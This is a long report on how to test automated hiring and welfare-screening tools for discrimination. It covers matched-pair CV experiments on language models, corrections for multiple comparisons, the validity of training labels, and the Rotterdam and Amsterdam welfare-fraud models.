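Testers first collect base CVs, preferably real ones for the jobs in question, and remove anything that already reveals the applicant's group. Then they choose a signal of the group, such as a first name. Kline and colleagues accepted a first name as distinctive if more than 90% of the people with it were of one race. They took names from the earlier experiment and from a database of North Carolina speeding tickets, and added surnames from the census. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender, from a list that earlier researchers had validated with voter and mortgage records. It treats a label such as "Black female" as a description of the name, not of a person, which is right because the test measures only the response to the name.

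Testers can also change details other than the applicant's name. A graduation year can signal age, membership of a student club can signal sexual orientation, and a line at the top of the CV can state the applicant's gender. A benefits agency could change the name or nationality on a claim in the same way, provided that nationality does not affect entitlement.

The testers then score both versions of each CV against the same job description and subtract:

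difference for one CV = score with signal A − score with signal B

The estimate is the average of these differences over all the CVs. If the testers use several names for each group, they average over the names first. For a tool that outputs only yes or no, the estimate is the share of pairs in which only A gets a yes minus the share in which only B does.

### Why pairs need fewer cases

CVs differ far more from one another than two versions of the same CV do. Suppose that a tool scores four CVs under two names:

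| CV | Name A | Name B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 40 | 2 |
| 2 | 58 | 57 | 1 |
| 3 | 71 | 69 | 2 |
| 4 | 89 | 88 | 1 |
| Average | 65 | 63.5 | 1.5 |

If the A and B scores came from eight unrelated applicants, a gap of 1.5 points could easily be due to chance. The scores within each column range over nearly 50 points, so the standard error of the gap would be about 14 points. With matched pairs, the standard error depends only on the variation in the last column, and it falls to 0.3 points.

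If the scores have the same variance under both names and a correlation of r across CVs, a paired test needs only 1 − r times as many cases as an unpaired one. At a correlation of 0.95, it needs a twentieth as many.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied the method to 14 language models. The study created 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates for about 6,000 real US job postings, using names from the two field experiments, and asked each model to answer yes or no to a phone interview for each candidate. Gemma-4-31B-it, which Google released in 2026, gave both candidates the same answer in all but 547 pairs. Only the Black-named candidate got a yes in 354 of those pairs, and only the white-named candidate did in the other 193. The difference of 161 pairs out of 24,024 is a gap of 0.67 percentage points in favour of Black names, with a standard error of about 0.10. Two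 unrelated samples of the same size would have had a standard error of 0.46, too large to distinguish the gap from chance. Unrelated samples would need about 22 times as many applications to match the paired test's precision.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Testers usually make more than one comparison. Each comparison has a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the measured one if the signal made no difference. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. At that threshold, someone who runs 14 independent tests on tools unaffected by names has a 51% chance of at least one false alarm.

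The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so for 14 tests it lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0036. When Gao and colleagues applied it, two of the race gaps were no longer significant, those for Grok-4.1-fast (p = 0.019) and Gemini-2.5-flash (p = 0.041).

Bonferroni is strict and can miss real differences when there are dozens of groups. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. Testers sort the m p-values from smallest to largest and compare the first with 0.05 ÷ m, the second with twice that, and so on. They accept every result up to the last one that is under its threshold. With p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.035 and 0.30, testers would accept four results, compared with one under Bonferroni. Kline and colleagues used a related method to identify 23 firms that discriminated against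 Black applicants, and expected no more than about one of the 23 to be a mistake.

### Wilson and Caliskan's test and its re-analysis

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) applied matched-pair testing to embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are. An employer can use such a model to rank CVs by their similarity to a job description. The researchers used 554 CVs and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, and put names associated with Black and white men and women at the top of each CV. They ranked the CVs with E5-mistral-7b-instruct, GritLM-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral, then tested whether each group had an equal share of the top-ranked CVs.

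White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Male names had a significant advantage in 52% and female names in 11.1%, according to HR Dive. In some comparisons Black men were at a disadvantage every time. The models tested are now old, and the result is mainly of historical interest, but people still quote the 85% figure and often misread it. It is the share of tests in which white names did significantly better, and it doesn't measure how large the advantage was.

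Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reanalysed the data to measure the size of the advantage. For GritLM-7B, they calculated an impact ratio between white and Black men from the top 50 CVs in each search. The ratio averaged 0.76 and ranged from 0.04 to 1. It was below four-fifths in 55% of searches, but below two-thirds in only 21%. They estimated the probability of harm at between about 20% and 57%, depending on the threshold used to define harm.

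Reporting size and frequency together is a clear improvement, but both percentages need a baseline. The ratio divides the lower selection rate by the higher one, so any uneven split reduces it, whichever group gains. If a coin toss decided each of the 50 places, the ratio would average about 0.81 and would be below four-fifths in 48% of searches. Coin tosses are only a rough model of a tool that ignores names, because versions of the same CV would tend to rank together. Even so, much of the 55% may be due to chance. The original significance tests and the lowest ratio, which corresponds to a 48–2 split, are better evidence that GritLM-7B responded to names.

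### Models from 2026

Newer language models show smaller gaps, often in the opposite direction. The table gives Gao and colleagues' results for the four 2026 models in their study, with GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023 for comparison. Gaps are in percentage points, and positive numbers mean an advantage for white or male names.

| Model | Share of "yes" answers in the race test | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
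| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 (not significant after correction) |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

None of the 13 models released after 2023 significantly favoured white names. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected for bias, but the study's design can't test this, and it includes only one model from 2023. The gaps are also small in legal terms. GLM-5.1 has the largest race gap of the four 2026 models, yet its impact ratio is about 0.98. A matched-pair test with enough cases will detect unequal treatment far too small to breach the four-fifths rule.

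*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) compares two more recent OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, with two "decision models", JEV 1.13.0 and Laya. Decision models return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The researchers used 572 real CVs without names and 11 job descriptions, one for each occupation. Every model rated the CVs on the same seven criteria, and the researchers combined these ratings into a score from 0 to 100. They then added one line to a CV, either a name or an explicit statement such as "Gender: Female", and scored it again while leaving its competitors unchanged.

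They also scored the unaltered CVs seven times to see how much the results varied between identical runs. In the table, the first two columns show average score differences between names. The last column shows the chance that the model scores a suitable CV above an unsuitable one, measured on a separate set of 1,759 labelled pairs of CVs and job descriptions. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Model | Female minus male | Black minus white | Typical variation between identical runs | Top-five places that changed on a rerun | Suitable CV ranked higher |
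|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV 1.13.0 | +0.16 | +0.24 | 0.50 | 2.9% | 0.632 |
| Laya | −0.08 | −0.07 | 0 | 0% | 0.520 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +0.23 | −0.02 | 4.11 | 29.6% | 0.647 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.26 | +0.03 | 1.43 | 18.3% | 0.636 |

The differences are statistically significant for JEV and Laya but not for the two GPT-6 models. This doesn't show that the GPT-6 models are fairer, because GPT-6 Luna's scores vary so much between runs that the test could easily miss a gap as large as any it found in JEV. The noise alone puts a margin of error of about half a point on an average over 572 CVs. For an applicant near the cut-off, this random variation, which is a poor basis for choosing people but not a discriminatory one, probably affects the outcome more than the name does.

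The names are a weak point. The researchers used only two per group for each CV, and GPT-6 Luna, one of the models they were testing, generated the lists.

### A pipeline for applicant-ranking software

Companies retrain their ranking software often, and building new pairs by hand each time is slow. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), most of whose authors work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, describes a pipeline that automates this work. A language model writes CVs that contain no personal details and then produces variants that add them. Some of the CVs deliberately don't fit the job, so testers can detect when a personal detail moves an unqualified applicant up the list as well as when it moves a qualified one down.

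The demonstration used a fine-tuned version of Google's EmbeddingGemma to rank CVs for five jobs, with 100 base candidates and ten versions of each CV. Nine measures for each of the ten versions gave 90 checks, of which 86 passed, four needed investigation and none failed. Seven of the passes were certain in advance because they compared the neutral version with itself. Average scores hardly changed, but candidates moved an average of between four and five places in a list of 100. When many candidates have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can reorder them.

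Three features of the design make the clean result less reassuring. Each variant changes several details at once, so if older disabled women do worse than the young, non-disabled man of the neutral version, nobody can tell which detail was responsible. The check that a variant has kept its qualifications uses the ranker's own score, so a changed score could equally come from the bias that the audit is looking for. Most seriously, the pipeline ranks the candidates in each variant only against one another. If the software took ten points off every disabled applicant, their order would stay the same and the software would pass every rank-based measure. Only the comparison of raw scores would reveal the penalty. Ul Haq and colleagues avoided this problem by changing one CV at a time in an otherwise fixed pool.

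### What else a name signals

A name can suggest a person's class, age or nationality as well as race. If employers respond to a name because it suggests poverty, a gap in contact rates between Black and white names may partly reflect class. Kline and colleagues checked for this by comparing names within each group. Distinctively Black names differ considerably in the family backgrounds of the people who have them, but the researchers found no significant differences between these names in how often employers contacted applicants. They concluded that the names mainly conveyed race and gender.

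That is a good reply for human recruiters but not for software. Wilson and Caliskan found that the results depended on how often the names appeared in a large body of text similar to language models' training data. Changing how they matched names on frequency could reverse which race had the advantage in most tests. Some of the apparent response to race may therefore be a response to unfamiliar words. Testers can reduce the problem by using many names per group, matching them on frequency, and reporting results for each name. They can also state the attribute outright, but real applicants seldom do, and a model may recognise the line as a test.

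### Unlikely applicants

Changing only one detail can create a profile that almost no real person has, such as a man who attended a women's college. PopResume objects to inserted demographic details for this reason. A tool may react to the odd combination rather than to the group. Results from a bare CV also may not predict how the tool behaves with the details of a real vacancy included.

Advocates can reply that a pair need not be typical, because the test measures treatment. In the field experiment, employers contacted 24% of the fictitious applicants, so they evidently found them believable. There is no such check on software. Restricting the test to plausible swaps helps, but leaves out some of the signals that matter. Real CVs can reveal a person's group through schools, affiliations and career gaps, as Ul Haq and colleagues acknowledge. A tool that deletes names before scoring will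 pass any test that changes only names, even if it marks down everyone who attended a women's college.

### What a zero difference leaves open

A tool can have an average difference of zero and still respond to names. GPT-5.4-mini had no significant race gap, yet it gave the two candidates different answers in 1,775 of 24,024 pairs, favoring the white name 871 times and the Black name 904 times. These differences nearly cancel out in the average, but each one still disadvantages an applicant. Testers should therefore report how often the answers differ as well as the average difference, and compare that rate with how often the answers differ when the tool evaluates the same file twice.

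A tool can also treat everyone alike because it can't judge who is qualified. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested eight widely used AI platforms with matched CVs, then with CVs that didn't suit the job. Several platforms that had looked relatively unbiased could not tell relevant experience from irrelevant. Laya similarly shows small average gaps between names, but its ranking of suitable and unsuitable CVs is close to chance. Detecting this problem requires a second test of whether the tool picks the right people, using labels or pairs built so that one candidate is better.

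The most important limitation of matched-pair tests is that they hold qualifications fixed, so they cannot detect unequal outcomes that arise through qualifications. Suppose a tool passes everyone with a degree and nobody without one, and 40% of one group's applicants and 20% of another's have degrees. The two applicants in each matched pair will always get the same result, but the second group will pass at half the rate of the first, an impact ratio of 0.5. If the job doesn't need a degree, the second group has a serious complaint, and testing more matched pairs would not reveal it.

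Defenders of matched-pair tests can fairly answer that they were never meant to measure adverse impact. A sample of real applicants shows how outcomes differ between groups, and matched pairs help show whether the tool's response to group membership is one reason for the difference. An employer that has run only matched pairs cannot conclude that its tool has no adverse impact.

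## The case for checking what the labels measure

A matched-pair test that changes only a name needs no labels, so it can't show whether a tool picks suitable people. Error rates can show this, but only if the labels are right. Suppose an employer draws a perfect random sample of its applicants and labels each one "suitable" if a recruiter shortlisted them. The test then measures how well the tool imitates the recruiter. If the recruiter overlooks good candidates who trained abroad, a tool that does the same will score well, and a larger sample will only make the misleading score more precise. Some specialists would therefore examine the labels before the sample.

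### From a concept to a recorded answer

Nobody can observe job performance directly, so employers infer it from measures such as sales figures or a manager's rating. Social scientists call such a concept a construct. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that computer scientists often forget the assumptions behind these measures and treat them as the construct itself.

Their closest example to job performance is teacher effectiveness, which many US school districts have estimated from changes in pupils' test scores. Tim Clifford, an experienced New York teacher, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability rarely changes that much in a year, so the scores were unreliable. Another teacher, Sarah Wysocki, received a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents. A tool that predicted such scores accurately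 could still pick the wrong teachers.

A measure can also be reliable but wrong in the same way every time. Construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures its intended concept. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, which this report applies to a manager's rating used as a label for job performance.

| Aspect of validity | Question about the rating |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the ratings look plausible to people who know the work? |
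| Content | Do they cover the important parts of the job and nothing else? |
| Convergent | Do they agree with other sound measures of performance? |
| Discriminant | Do they partly measure something else, such as how much the manager likes the person? |
| Predictive | Do they predict related outcomes that played no part in the rating, such as customer complaints? |
| Hypothesis | Do they fit what people already know about performance, for instance that new staff improve with practice? |
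| Consequential | What happens to staff when the employer relies on the ratings? |

The validity of a label is a matter of degree. Agreement between two measures is also weak evidence that they are valid if nobody has validated either. For example, two scores that both treat arrests as a record of crimes will tend to agree, even though police make false arrests and miss many crimes.

Even income, which sounds easy to measure, can be measured incorrectly. The UK's Universal Credit system added up a claimant's wages over a one-month period that began when they applied. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and would then receive too little in benefits. In a test set labelled using this calculation, the mistake would have counted as correct.

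### Health costs and health needs

The classic example of a misleading label comes from US healthcare, where hospitals use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex health needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one such product, which predicted each patient's medical costs on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. The researchers compared its scores with the later health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

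The software had almost no racial bias when judged by costs, but a large bias when judged by health. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year, compared with $4,995 for white patients. At the score that automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Blood pressure, blood sugar and other test results also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

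The gap arose because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. Possible reasons include poorer access to care, distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors. The software did not use race as an input, but by predicting costs accurately it underestimated Black patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the gap in health would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

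They then trained three new models the same way, each with a different label, and looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
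| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predicted all the outcomes reasonably well, so a developer who looked only at accuracy could have defended any of them. But the Black share of the top group was almost twice as large with one label as with another. The software's manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

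### Labels that depend on who was checked

Selective labels can mislead even if every check is accurate. Suppose a benefits agency has two groups of 5,000 claimants, and 4% of the claims in each contain an irregularity. It randomly checks 1,000 people in one group and 250 in the other, and records everyone else as clean.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| True irregularities | 200 | 200 |
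| People checked | 1,000 | 250 |
| Irregularities found | 40 | 10 |
| Recorded rate | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Group A appears four times as likely to have an irregular claim, only because the agency checked it four times as often. Suppose the agency tests a perfect tool, which flags exactly the 200 irregular claims in each group. According to the labels, 160 of its flags in Group A and 190 in Group B are wrong. Its measured precision is 20% for Group A and 5% for Group B, although the true figure is 100% for both.

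*Improving Fair Predictions Using Variational Inference In Causal Models* (2020) describes a Dutch model that used labels like these: 1 for anyone a municipality had told to repay unlawful welfare, and 0 for everyone else. The zeros included people nobody had checked. People found to have claimed unlawfully also lost their benefits, which lowered their incomes. If the income data came from after that decision, a model could use the drop in income to identify people labelled 1, which would not help find new cases.

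In the worked example, the agency could correct the recorded rates by leaving out everyone it hadn't checked, since 40 out of 1,000 and 10 out of 250 are both 4%. But this works only because the agency chose whom to check at random, not because caseworkers were suspicious of them.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Rotterdam trained its model on checks of both kinds. Between 2017 and 2021, the Dutch city used the model, built with the consultancy Accenture, to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. Hundreds of people lost their benefits, according to *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The newsroom obtained the model from the city and found training data that officials had accidentally left in the code of another file.

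The city had trained the model only on people it had already investigated. It had picked some at random and others because of anonymous tips or campaigns aimed at particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% in a random sample of recipients. The "fraud" label also included honest mistakes, so it was a poor measure of fraud even for people the city had investigated properly.

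Lighthouse Reports found only 52 people under 27 in the training data, where a representative set would have had about 880. Age was still the most influential of the model's 315 variables, and being young raised a person's score. The way the city chose people could also create false patterns. If tips uncover more irregularities than campaigns do, and women are more often the subject of tips, a model will associate women with irregularities even if men break the rules just as often.

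Accenture had promised "unbiased citizen outcomes", according to the Pulitzer Center, a journalism organisation. The city's code included a check for groups that the model flagged too often, but the city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run such code. The journalists ran their own test by scoring two copies of every record, one that rated the person's Dutch as poor and one that rated it as good. The copies with the poor rating were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged. But the journalists couldn't compare error rates between groups, because the city withheld the labels. They also didn't know which people the city had picked at random, whose labels would have been the most useful.

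van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that the city could have found the problem before launch by examining the model's categories. These included language courses, household composition and past relationships, which they connect to a long history of suspicion towards migrant mothers in Dutch welfare policy. Such a review is cheap and needs no labels, and it might well have stopped this model. It can't show how many people a model would wrongly flag, though, and agencies would still need sound labels for that.

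### How psychologists validate a selection test

Employers have a similar problem, since they learn how well applicants perform only if they hire them. Personnel psychologists dealt with this long before employers used machine learning. They usually begin with a job analysis, in which they watch people work and ask staff and supervisors which tasks matter most. They use the results to decide what a selection test should measure and what should count as good performance.

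Next they check whether people with higher test scores do better at the job. In a predictive study, they test applicants and compare the scores with job performance months or years later. In a concurrent study, they test current employees, which is quicker, but these employees may differ from applicants in experience and motivation. Either way, the usual result is a correlation, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

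Hiring only the top scorers makes this correlation misleadingly low, an effect called restriction of range. Suppose that scores and performance have a correlation of 0.50 among all applicants, and that the employer hires the top 20% by score. The people hired have similar scores, so other influences account for more of the variation in their performance. If both measures follow a normal distribution, the correlation among the people hired is only about 0.26. Psychologists can correct for this with a standard formula:

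corrected correlation = r × u ÷ √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among the people hired, and u is the standard deviation of scores among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among those hired. In this example u is 2.14, and the formula gives 0.50 again. The formula assumes that the relationship is the same at every score level and that the employer selected people on this score alone. If interviews also influenced who was hired, the corrected correlation may still be wrong.

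The Uniform Guidelines, which also contain the four-fifths rule, generally call for evidence of validity when a selection procedure has an adverse impact. An employer can show that scores are related to job performance, that the test is a fair sample of the work (a typing test for a typist, say), or that it measures a trait that matters for the job. A study of the first kind should include a review of the job and use performance measures that reflect important work and have been examined for bias. As far as feasible, the people in the study should resemble the normal applicants for the job, including in race and sex. The relationship between scores and performance should normally be significant at the 5% level. A vendor's marketing claims or a test's general reputation are not enough. If the guidelines were rescinded, employers would lose this official checklist but still face the same statistical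 problems.

### CVs with a known better candidate

Published validation studies of hiring software are rare. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) cite an investigation of 18 vendors that found only one vendor had published any such study. They wanted a test that outsiders could run without performance records and that didn't treat recruiters' past choices as correct, so they wrote pairs of CVs in which one candidate has all of the other's relevant qualifications and at least one more.

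The researchers collected 186 real job advertisements, covering 25 job titles, from the recruitment platform Greenhouse. A language model listed the required and preferred qualifications in each advertisement and wrote a basic CV with exactly the required ones. It then made a stronger version by adding one, two or three preferred qualifications, or a weaker one by removing required qualifications. For a second kind of test, the model reworded the basic CV without changing the qualifications, and the researchers gave the two versions different signals of race and gender. Some signals were names, and others were explicit, such as an award from a professional association for a particular group.

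Of the 6,809 pairs, 2,361 had a better candidate and 4,448 had two equally qualified candidates. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote some of the CVs, in case models favoured their own writing. The researchers read 80 pairs by hand and removed four with minor errors.

#### Choosing the better candidate

Nine models compared the CVs in each pair and could choose one or abstain. The table shows how often they chose the better candidate. The first figure in each cell is for CVs written by Claude and the second is for those written by Gemini. The last column shows the share of each model's errors that were abstentions rather than choices of the weaker candidate.

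| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart | Errors that were abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87%, 93% | 97%, 99% | 99%, 99% | 93% |
| GPT-5 | 83%, 90% | 93%, 98% | 98%, 99% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82%, 88% | 94%, 96% | 98%, 98% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74%, 82% | 93%, 97% | 96%, 99% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73%, 84% | 90%, 96% | 95%, 99% | 84% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66%, 73% | 84%, 93% | 91%, 95% | 94% |
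| Llama 3.1 8B | 64%, 67% | 74%, 77% | 73%, 81% | 35% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50%, 59% | 74%, 90% | 86%, 97% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44%, 50% | 66%, 77% | 76%, 88% | 94% |

Claude Sonnet 4 chose the weaker candidate in about 0.3% of pairs, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in about 18%. Llama 3.3 70B did no better than chance when the candidates were one qualification apart, mainly because it often declined to choose. An employer could send the undecided cases to a recruiter, but not if the tool must rank every applicant.

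The models did worse on CVs that were less like the original ones. Their average score was 6 percentage points lower for nurse practitioners than for software engineers, and it fell by 9 points when the researchers adapted real software engineers' CVs from Reddit. Rewording the instructions usually made little difference, but one rewording cut Gemma's score for software engineers from 96% to 69%.

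These labels are open to question too. In one pair, the only advantage of the candidate labelled better was a sentence claiming "technical curiosity and passion", and six of the nine models abstained. Many recruiters would also ignore that sentence. In another pair, seven of eight models abstained when comparing a candidate with a computer science degree and one who listed no education. The advertisement had asked for a degree "or equivalent practical experience", so the candidate without a degree may also have met the requirement. Some of the errors on pairs that differ by one qualification are therefore probably reasonable judgements. Castleman and colleagues call their measure criterion validity, but unlike the psychologists' studies, it uses no data on job performance.

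#### Treating equal candidates equally

When the candidates were equally qualified, the right answer was to abstain. Most models did so less than 90% of the time when the CVs contained signals of race and gender. For software engineers, Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained in 99% of these pairs, Llama 3.3 70B in 96% and Llama 3.1 8B in 18%. Llama 3.3 70B scores well here partly because it abstains so readily, so employers need to check its results on pairs with unequally qualified candidates too.

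When models did choose between equals, they tended to favour women and Black candidates. With explicit signals, they wrongly preferred white men 14% of the time, compared with an average of 24% for the other three groups. Castleman and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected for earlier bias, as Gao and colleagues also suspected. But part of the gap may be a reaction to how odd an award from an association of white professionals would look on a CV. With names alone, the rates were between 10% and 12% for all four groups.

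The researchers also made the models choose one candidate from every equal pair. White men then had the lowest selection rates overall, although GPT-5 showed negligible differences between groups. When one candidate was better, the models overrated candidates of different races and genders at similar rates.

All nine models date from 2024 or 2025. The larger, newer ones were generally better at choosing the stronger candidate, so the leading models of late 2026 would probably score higher. The method will probably stay useful for longer than the scores, because an employer can run it on its own job advertisements. Castleman and colleagues describe good results as necessary but not sufficient, which seems right because real applicants seldom differ so neatly.

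### What flawed labels can still show

Defenders of ordinary testing reply that no label is perfect, and that imperfect ones can still expose a bad tool. Suppose 10% of the labels for a yes-or-no decision are wrong at random. A tool that is right 95% of the time will appear right 86% of the time, and one that is right 60% of the time will appear right 58% of the time. The gap shrinks from 35 points to 28, which is still wide enough to tell the two tools apart.

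Rotterdam's model supports this reply. It was only 50% better than random selection at predicting fraud, according to the city's own evaluation. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed its accuracy curve for Lighthouse Reports, called it "essentially random guessing". The labels may partly explain the poor performance, but the city had trained the model to predict them. The city had little reason to trust the scores, whether the problem was the model or the labels.

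The reply is much weaker when label errors vary by group. Testing the hospital software against health costs was enough to show that it predicted something useful, but not to reveal its racial bias. If a tool does badly on flawed labels, there is good reason to investigate it, but doing well on them is not a good reason to trust it.

### Repairing the labels

Random checks are the most direct remedy for selective labels. In the worked example, the agency checked one in five people in Group A and one in 20 in Group B, so each irregularity it found represents 5 in Group A and 20 in Group B. This gives an estimated 200 irregularities in each group, a rate of 4%, with a standard error of 0.6 percentage points for Group A and 1.2 for Group B. The agency must record which checks were random, because these weights don't apply to checks prompted by tip-offs. The main burden falls on honest claimants,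 who make up 96% of the people checked in this example.

Employers can give a random sample of rejected applicants an interview or a short piece of real work and compare the results with the tool's scores. This is easier and cheaper than hiring rejected applicants at random to see how they turn out. It can show whether the tool is turning away people who can do the work, but not how they would have performed after a year.

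Expert relabelling is better suited to labels that exist for everyone but may be wrong. At least two experts judge each sampled case against written criteria, without seeing the tool's output or the original decision. If they often disagree, the tool's measured error rate partly depends on whose judgement the testers used. Agreement is reassuring only if the experts don't share prejudices. In benefits work, relabelling means deciding claims again, and it is debatable whether the law always gives one right answer.

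Testers can also score a tool against several labels, much as Obermeyer and colleagues did with costs and health. An employer might use managers' ratings, a work-sample test and the number of mistakes customers report. If the tool seems to overrate one group only when managers' ratings are the label, the employer should examine the ratings before changing the tool.

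## The case for evidence from live use

Even a test set with sound labels may contain only past or invented cases. Once a tool is in service, it scores people who had not applied when the testers drew their sample, and its scores go to staff who may follow, ignore or misread them. Supporters of live evidence therefore want a limited trial on real cases before full use, and monitoring afterwards. Public agencies have produced little evidence of this kind. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of five years of real decisions in a public employment system, notes how few independent evaluations of deployed systems exist. In one of the best-documented trials, in Amsterdam, a tool that had passed its tests seemed to go wrong in a new way.

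### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and may refer it for investigation. Investigators can request bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from a city policy adviser in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a higher share of its investigations, and reduce bias.

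Employees made the final decision on applications that Smart Check flagged. According to the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, one enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and an employee from the income department then decided the claim. Income staff also handled the unflagged applications and could still refer one for investigation.

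The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each input so that staff can see what raised a score. Its 15 inputs came from the population register (address and housing) and the income department (previous benefits, assets and income). The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can stand in for ethnicity. It removed age after the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their representatives, objected. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

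The labels came from about 3,400 past investigations, so the model learned from people officials had already picked out, as Rotterdam's model did. More than half of these cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The city admitted to Lighthouse Reports that staff had interpreted the label subjectively.

#### The first version

The city tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it compared the share of each group's applicants whom the model wrongly flagged. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western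 one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

Lighthouse Reports obtained fuller results for this version. The percentages below are theirs, and the counts are whole numbers that fit them.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% (303 of 876) | 53.0% (183 of 345) |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone | 13.7% (120 of 876) | 17.7% (61 of 345) |
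| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% (120 of 464) | 43.9% (61 of 139) |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% (120 of 303) | 33.3% (61 of 183) |

The gap on the city's chosen measure (second row) is 4 percentage points with a standard error of 2.4, so it could be due to chance. The gap in the third row is 18 points, almost four times its standard error, so the model treated blameless Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differently. The gap was much smaller on the city's measure because fewer of the non-Dutch applicants were blameless.

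#### Reweighting and the pilot

The city then retrained the model on reweighted data. Among cases labeled as worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among the other cases. This weakened the link between nationality and the label, so inputs that were proxies for nationality became less predictive.

The correction worked on the earlier applications. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrong flags, and so did Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had become less fair to parents, a group the city had not checked.

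In the 2023 pilot, the model scored nearly 1,600 new applications, and a flag could now lead to a real investigation. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations but increased it. According to Lighthouse Reports, it was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation.

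The city's own evaluation was more favorable. According to a summary on openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Accounts also differ on how the pilot worked. The Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, any comparison of the model with caseworkers must rely on figures from an earlier period.

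In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing. The city went back to its caseworkers, who were biased in the same direction as the pilot.

### Could chance explain the reversal?

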